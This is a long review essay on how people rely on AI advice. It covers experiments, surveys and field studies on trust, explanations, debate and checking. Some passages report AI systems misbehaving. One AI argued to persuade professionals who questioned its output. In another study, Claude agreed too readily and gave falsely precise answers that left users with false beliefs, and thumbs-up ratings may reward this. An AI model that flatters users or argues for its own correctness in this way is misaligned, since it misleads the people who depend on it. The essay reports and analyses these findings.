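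An AI can also convey uncertainty by showing that parts of its evidence conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict, and some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of the participants read the AI's reasons as well.

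| What people saw | Agreement rate (per cent) | Recovery rate (per cent) | Final accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68 | 44 | 62 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72 | 36 | 63 |
| Overall verdict with reasons | 72 | 40 | 64 |
| All verdicts with reasons | 77 | 35 | 67 |

The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so people did better the more they followed it. Participants with the most information still scored 8 points lower than they would have by accepting every verdict. As participants received more information, their agreement rate rose and their recovery rate fell by similar amounts, as would happen if they had simply become more willing to agree.

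Showing the separate verdicts affected decisions only when the verdicts matched, raising the agreement rate from 71 to 80 per cent and cutting the recovery rate from 37.5 to 25 per cent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts matched. Participants couldn't have known this, and in many real systems matching verdicts probably are some evidence that an answer is right. It was therefore reasonable to find them reassuring, though both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistake. But participants should then also have been more wary of the overall verdict when the separate verdicts conflicted, and they weren't.

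Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. This alone would avoid the harm from false reassurance, but it wouldn't help anyone catch an error, since people ignored the conflicts. They also propose explaining why the verdicts differ and what this means for the answer's reliability, which nobody in their experiment was told. They describe similar problems in earlier research with several AI systems, where a second AI that disagreed made people rely less on the first whether or not the first was right, and a unanimous panel encouraged over-reliance.

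Opposing arguments may work better when both sides have to produce evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had two people argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote short passages from it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when a single adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had only the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

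Much of the improvement from 60 to 88 per cent must come from the quotations, which gave judges their only view of the story. The comparison with a single adviser is fairer, but researchers made that adviser argue for the wrong answer in many cases, whereas people normally consult an AI that is meant to answer correctly and usually does. Researchers have yet to show that debate leads to better decisions than a good AI's own answer. Debate also depends on evidence that the judge can weigh, and someone without medical training could hardly weigh two AIs' competing claims about a mole.

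### Making people think first

Designers can also make the AI's advice harder to accept without thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions. For example, people may have to wait for the AI's advice or give their own answer before they see it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

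But forcing also made people accept fewer right recommendations, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, each percentage point lost there cancels out four points gained in recovering from wrong recommendations. Participants also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would reject the ones that worked. Forcing most helped people who enjoy demanding mental tasks. They may already be the most likely to check an AI's answers, so forcing may be a poor remedy for people who rarely check.

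Answering first also tends to make people keep their opinions, right or wrong, as it seemed to do with doctors. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up when the AI disagreed. They may have become attached to those answers or had better reasons for them. Making people wait doesn't seem to be enough either. Mishra and colleagues made everyone look at each car for at least 20 seconds, but matching verdicts still led people to miss more of the AI's errors.

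Forcing would have smaller drawbacks if an app used it only on doubtful answers. In the earlier example, the AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 30 as unsure, half of which are right. Among those 30, a point lost from the agreement rate cancels out one point gained in the recovery rate, instead of four. Users would also be interrupted in only 30 of 100 cases, which might annoy them less. This again requires an AI that can reliably flag the answers it is likely to get wrong.

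### Practice and feedback

Ventura and colleagues found no sign that participants' trust in the AI came to match its performance any better as they used it, although trust drifted slightly downwards over the 15 photographs. Participants never found out which moles were melanomas, so they could learn what output to expect from the system but not when it was wrong.

People can learn from feedback, as Jones and colleagues' students did, but those students only had to learn whether to trust a chatbot at all. Learning which of a good system's answers to reject takes more examples, because its mistakes are rare. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who practises on 15 random cases will see one or two mistakes on average, and has about a one in five chance of seeing none. She could hardly learn from so few mistakes that the system does badly with, say, moles on the scalp.

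A practice session can include extra mistakes to make up for this. Vasconcelos and colleagues let people practise on mazes with the AI and told them after each one whether they had been right. They added this training because people in pilot tests behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. Participants then had no feedback in the main task, where the coloured line helped them with the largest mazes. Every group had the training, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

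A mole app could offer similar practice with photographs of moles that doctors have already diagnosed. But if half of the app's practice answers were wrong, users might conclude that it is wrong half the time. They would also need to know its real accuracy, and to practise on the kinds of moles and photographs they will use it on.

### Asking the AI questions

A fixed explanation may not answer the question a person has, so some researchers let people ask their own. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided by themselves from 11 facts about each applicant, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Some explored explanations on a dashboard. Others got the same kinds of explanation by asking questions in a conversation, such as which facts had mattered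 most or what minimum change to the application would have reversed the prediction. In another version, a language model ran the conversation and wrote the replies.

Compared with the dashboard, conversation improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it only to a limited extent. People followed too many wrong predictions with either design, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that exploring explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that the language model's fluent replies made the explanations seem more plausible. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which a conversation persuaded students far more than a bare answer did.

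Conversation can expose an error only if the person asks the right question. A loan officer who suspects that a model puts too much weight on marital status can ask what would happen if the applicant were single. Someone without that suspicion won't think to ask, and an explanation may stop people wanting to ask anything. Kim and colleagues' participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 28 per cent of the time when it included one.

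The Harvard Business School AI Institute mentions research in which professionals questioned an AI to check its output. The AI sometimes responded with arguments to persuade them that it was right. Asking a mole app whether it is sure could therefore make a user more confident in a wrong answer.

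## Surveys and observation of AI in use

The woman with the mole chose her own app and uses it alone, without an attention check or a bonus for the right answer. Researchers study this kind of use by asking people about it, watching them at work or examining records of their conversations with AI. These methods come closer to ordinary use than an experiment with mazes, but they make it harder to tell whether people made good decisions.

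### What people say about trust and checking

One of the largest surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne researchers worked independently, but KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, partly funded their work.

Sixty-six per cent of respondents said they used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth said they used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Respondents had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effects on society. Part of the gap between stated trust and behaviour may come from asking about "trust" in general, since someone can expect a useful answer from a chatbot and still worry about what happens to her data.

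Three in five people said they could use AI effectively, although 61 per cent had no AI training and half said their knowledge of AI was limited. These answers differed between richer and poorer countries.

| Share of people who | Emerging economies (per cent) | Advanced economies (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 57 | 39 |
| Use it regularly | 80 | 58 |
| Say they are knowledgeable about it | 64 | 46 |
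| Say they can use it effectively | 74 | 51 |
| Have had some training | 50 | 32 |

Higher felt understanding therefore accompanies higher trust across groups of countries, as it does across individuals in experiments. But people in some countries are more likely to agree with any questionnaire statement, which could produce the same pattern.

The survey included more than 32,000 employees, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *The New Times*, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that 66 per cent of them said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. More than half also admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. The true figures may be higher, because people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look bad.

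The 66 per cent figure is harder to interpret. It doesn't separate someone who once pasted in an unchecked summary from someone who does so every morning. It also counts people whose unchecked output was correct. If an AI almost never makes a mistake in routine emails, checking each one would waste time. The figure for mistakes, by contrast, is too low, because it leaves out every mistake that nobody noticed.

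In surveys, people also say they want explanations. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 179 students rated 12 possible features of AI systems that make recommendations. They gave their highest rating, a median of 5 out of 5, to explanations of the criteria behind a result. Most of the other features had a median of 4. However, the students were imagining a system in general, and they didn't have to give anything up to rate a feature as important. When Chan offered people an explanation of a real loan rating, fewer than half took it.

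### Confidence and critical thinking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. They asked about particular tasks, which gives more usable answers than asking about AI in general, and collected 936 examples of tasks people had used the tools for. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

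People reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with half the odds of reporting it (coefficient −0.69). Someone with a 60 per cent chance of reporting critical thinking would have a 43 per cent chance if she were one point more confident in the AI. The odds were about 30 per cent higher for each extra point of people's confidence in themselves, and about 36 per cent higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the result.

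General trust in AI made practically no difference (a coefficient of −0.01) once the analysis included these three ratings. Lee and colleagues think the confidence ratings for each task may already have accounted for the effect of general trust. If so, a general trust questionnaire is a poor way to identify people who don't check AI output, because the same person may check a legal letter carefully without checking a meeting summary at all.

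The reasons people gave for not thinking critically correspond closely to the terms in the earlier formula for the value of a check. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, which amounts to a low estimate of the chance of error. Another 58 described difficulties in inspecting the answer, such as not knowing the subject, which lower the chance that a check would catch anything. Fifty-five thought the task was trivial, so a wrong answer would do little harm. Forty-four had no time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Telling people to be more critical might address the first of these obstacles, but not the others.

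When people did check an answer, they usually compared it with something outside the AI, such as hospital guidelines or a web search. In their accounts, 114 people described doing this, while only 23 mentioned looking at the sources the AI had cited.

Lee and colleagues say their analysis can't establish whether confidence in AI makes people think less. People may be confident because the AI is good at the task, in which case thinking less about its answer is sensible. Thinking less could also keep confidence high, since someone who never checks the AI's answers will rarely find an error that would lower it. Some participants also seem to have confused finding a task easier with thinking less critically about it. The researchers had shown everyone examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have led people to recognise more of it in their own work.

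Self-reports are good evidence of how people see themselves and which reasons occur to them. They can't show whether the unchecked answers were wrong, because nobody in either survey examined the answers. People also can't report errors they missed. For example, the ChatGPT users who overestimated their scores on logic problems would honestly have said in a survey that they had done well.

### An algorithm that staff thought they understood

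DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a fashion company with employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. The study, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, measured what happened after people accepted or rejected advice. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns the Coach and Kate Spade brands, in an MIT Sloan School of Management article about the work, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

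These employees, called allocators, received recommendations from a simple algorithm for half of their decisions. It took a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks, a calculation the allocators could follow. For example, if a store had sold 10, 14 and 18 handbags and the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average would be 2 + 4.2 + 9, or about 15. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays, in a calculation the allocators could not follow.

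The two algorithms performed about equally well, but allocators accepted more recommendations from the one they couldn't interpret, at least when they felt very uncertain about demand. They also got better results with it. Being able to understand the simple algorithm led them to rely on it too little. When they overruled it, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue.

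To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting recommendations because they overestimated their understanding of the processes involved. Allocators often made up a story that connected the algorithm's inputs to its output, then adjusted the output to fit the story. An allocator might notice that last week's sales had raised the recommendation, decide that a sunny weekend explained those sales, and send fewer bags.

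This is a different failure from misunderstanding the algorithm. Anyone can work out a weighted average, so the allocators may have been able to score very well on a test of the calculation, which Chen and colleagues call g. Their mistake would then have been to think that understanding the calculation meant they also understood demand (f). The researchers didn't test allocators' understanding of either, so this account relies on what a small number of people said about their own decisions.

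The two algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to interpret. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, which DeStefano and colleagues call "social proofing the algorithm". Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the higher acceptance to this involvement combined with allocators' inability to question the model. The simple algorithm also didn't account for holidays, so allocators had some good reasons to correct it, even if their corrections did harm on average. A cleaner experiment would use one algorithm and hide its workings from a random half of the allocators.

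The result seems to contradict the experiments in which written reasons made people follow an AI more. One difference is that the allocators had already formed a judgement that conflicted with both algorithms' recommendations, and they could look for faults in the visible calculation. Lay people judging moles had only a short lesson to go on, and GPT-4V's reasons probably gave many of them information they lacked. A feeling of understanding may therefore make people surer of whatever they were already inclined to believe, so that people with no firm view rely on the advice too much and people who disagree with it rely on it too little. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could give the same explanation to people with strong and weak initial opinions.

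Later evidence on overrides is less one-sided. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied managers who could override an algorithm's prices in two field experiments. The overrides could reduce profits, especially those the researchers had predicted were likely to do badly, but they varied greatly in quality. A company could perhaps use such predictions to question only the doubtful overrides, instead of discouraging all of them.

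### Radiologists with tools that gave no reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina describe how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. In two of the departments, radiologists did not use the AI's results in their final decisions. In the third, they consistently used them, after putting effort into working out how the AI's claims related to their own.

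The tools in all three departments were opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why only two departments set the results aside. Radiologists in the third developed a way to question the results, even though the AI gave no explanations. The study doesn't show that this benefited patients, because observing how radiologists reach a diagnosis doesn't reveal whether the diagnosis is right. If the tools in the other two departments were poor, the radiologists there were right to ignore them.

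Allocators accepted an opaque model while radiologists rejected opaque tools, but their situations differed. The allocators knew that trusted colleagues had tested their model, and they were guessing at next week's demand, a task in which nobody has much expertise. Radiologists have trained for years to read the images in front of them and are accountable for the result. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury argue that experience makes people better at spotting an algorithm's errors but also more averse to its accurate advice. They therefore expect people with moderate experience to gain most. This aversion could explain why the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' clinical data kept so many of their own mistaken judgments, and it suggests that more expertise will not always lead to more appropriate reliance.

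### How often users question a chatbot

Language models have brought AI advice to people outside such workplaces, and companies that run chatbots have records of what these users type. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. It used an automated tool designed to protect privacy.

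Users refined their requests in 85.7 per cent of the conversations, but evaluated Claude's answers much less often. They pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3 per cent, questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8 per cent and checked facts in 8.7 per cent. These three rates were lower in conversations where Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code.

| Share of conversations in which users | Finished product (per cent) | No finished product (per cent) |
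|---|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Checked facts | 5.5 | 9.2 |

People may question polished work less because it looks complete, as the experiments on fluent explanations would suggest. Anthropic also mentions less worrying possibilities. Accuracy may matter less in designing a web page than in a legal analysis, and people can check code well by running it, which doesn't appear in the conversation.

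Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 per cent of the conversations, but we can't infer much about recovery from errors without knowing how often the reasoning was faulty, and the index doesn't include an error rate. Suppose users questioned only faulty reasoning. If it was faulty in 20 per cent of the conversations, they caught 79 per cent of the cases. If it was faulty in 60 per cent, they caught 26 per cent.

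Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and push back, which goes further than its data support. Users questioned the reasoning in 17.9 per cent of the conversations in which they refined their requests and in 3.2 per cent of the others. But longer conversations offer more opportunities for every behaviour, and careful people may both refine and question more. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, talking to a chatbot that argued for a wrong answer mostly made students more likely to accept that answer.

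### Ratings of conversations that may mislead

A second set of records shows how users rate conversations that could weaken their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a decision that should depend on the user's own values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a conversation usually doesn't reveal whether the harm occurred.

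Severe risks were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about health and under 1 per cent of those about software. Because software made up about 40 per cent of all use, the overall average is much lower than the rate for conversations about health or relationships.

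When Claude misled people, it more often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, or by giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely, such as what another person was thinking, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users then built on its replies and came back for more confirmation. In cases where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the summaries include remarks such as "this makes so much sense" and "the puzzle pieces are fitting together". These users felt that they understood, much as Nguyen describes in people drawn to conspiracy theories, and most expressed no regret.

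Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, as did those in which users appeared to have accepted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when people seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. In one group of these cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

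The low ratings in that last group are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs don't have this problem, and they fit the experiments in which satisfaction was a poor guide to decision quality. A person who has accepted a false belief has no reason to rate the conversation badly, so training a model to earn a thumbs up could encourage such conversations. However, when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither favoured nor discouraged risky answers by much.

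The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. The classifier came within one level of the human rating in over 95 per cent of test cases, but on a four-level scale this counts a "moderate" case labelled "severe" as a success. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate could greatly inflate their number. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases among 1.5 million conversations, compared with the 1,140 or so that it reported. The count of actual harm may also be too low, because it would leave out people who were misled and never mentioned it.

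In both projects, Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models to do the classifying. It has a commercial interest in reassuring results, although it published several that are not reassuring. Outsiders can reuse the prompts that Sharma and colleagues released, but they can't inspect the conversations. The results may not apply to other companies' chatbots, which may behave differently and attract different users.

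### Why decision quality is hard to measure outside the laboratory

Field studies and experiments both find that people's trust in AI doesn't always match their use of it, that many people don't check its advice, and that users can be satisfied with bad advice. The findings differ most on how often people ignore AI. Participants in an experiment usually have to look at the advice and respond to it, and even doctors judging written cases know that no patient is waiting. At work, people can leave a tool unopened or develop a habit of overruling it. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often people rely too little on AI, especially people who are confident in their own judgement.

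Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually see what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an algorithm recommends sending 12 handbags to a store, and the allocator sends eight. If the store sells all eight, the sales record doesn't show whether customers would have bought only eight or as many as 20. DeStefano and colleagues could draw conclusions only because they compared many decisions made with two different algorithms.

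In medicine, the most important outcomes often go unrecorded. Dermatologists examine the moles that an app flags but few of those it clears, so a clinic's records would include many of the app's false alarms but few of the cancers it missed. Those records would make the app look safer than it is.

People may also have a different goal from the one researchers measure. *Believing in Analytics* examined how store managers at the fashion chain Zara responded to recommended prices in clearance sales. Managers followed the recommendations more closely when the system predicted that a product would sell out during the sale, which suggests that they paid more attention to stock than to revenue. A manager who wants to clear stock may look like a poor decision-maker to an analyst who measures revenue. For advice about relationships, there may be no agreed measure of a good decision.

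A retailer could solve part of the problem by applying a random half of its allocators' overrides, using the algorithm's figure for the rest, and comparing sales. A hospital couldn't ignore a random half of its doctors' objections to an AI, but it could randomly choose which clinics show explanations alongside the AI's diagnoses. It could then follow all the patients, including those with a negative AI result, for long enough to find the cancers the AI missed.
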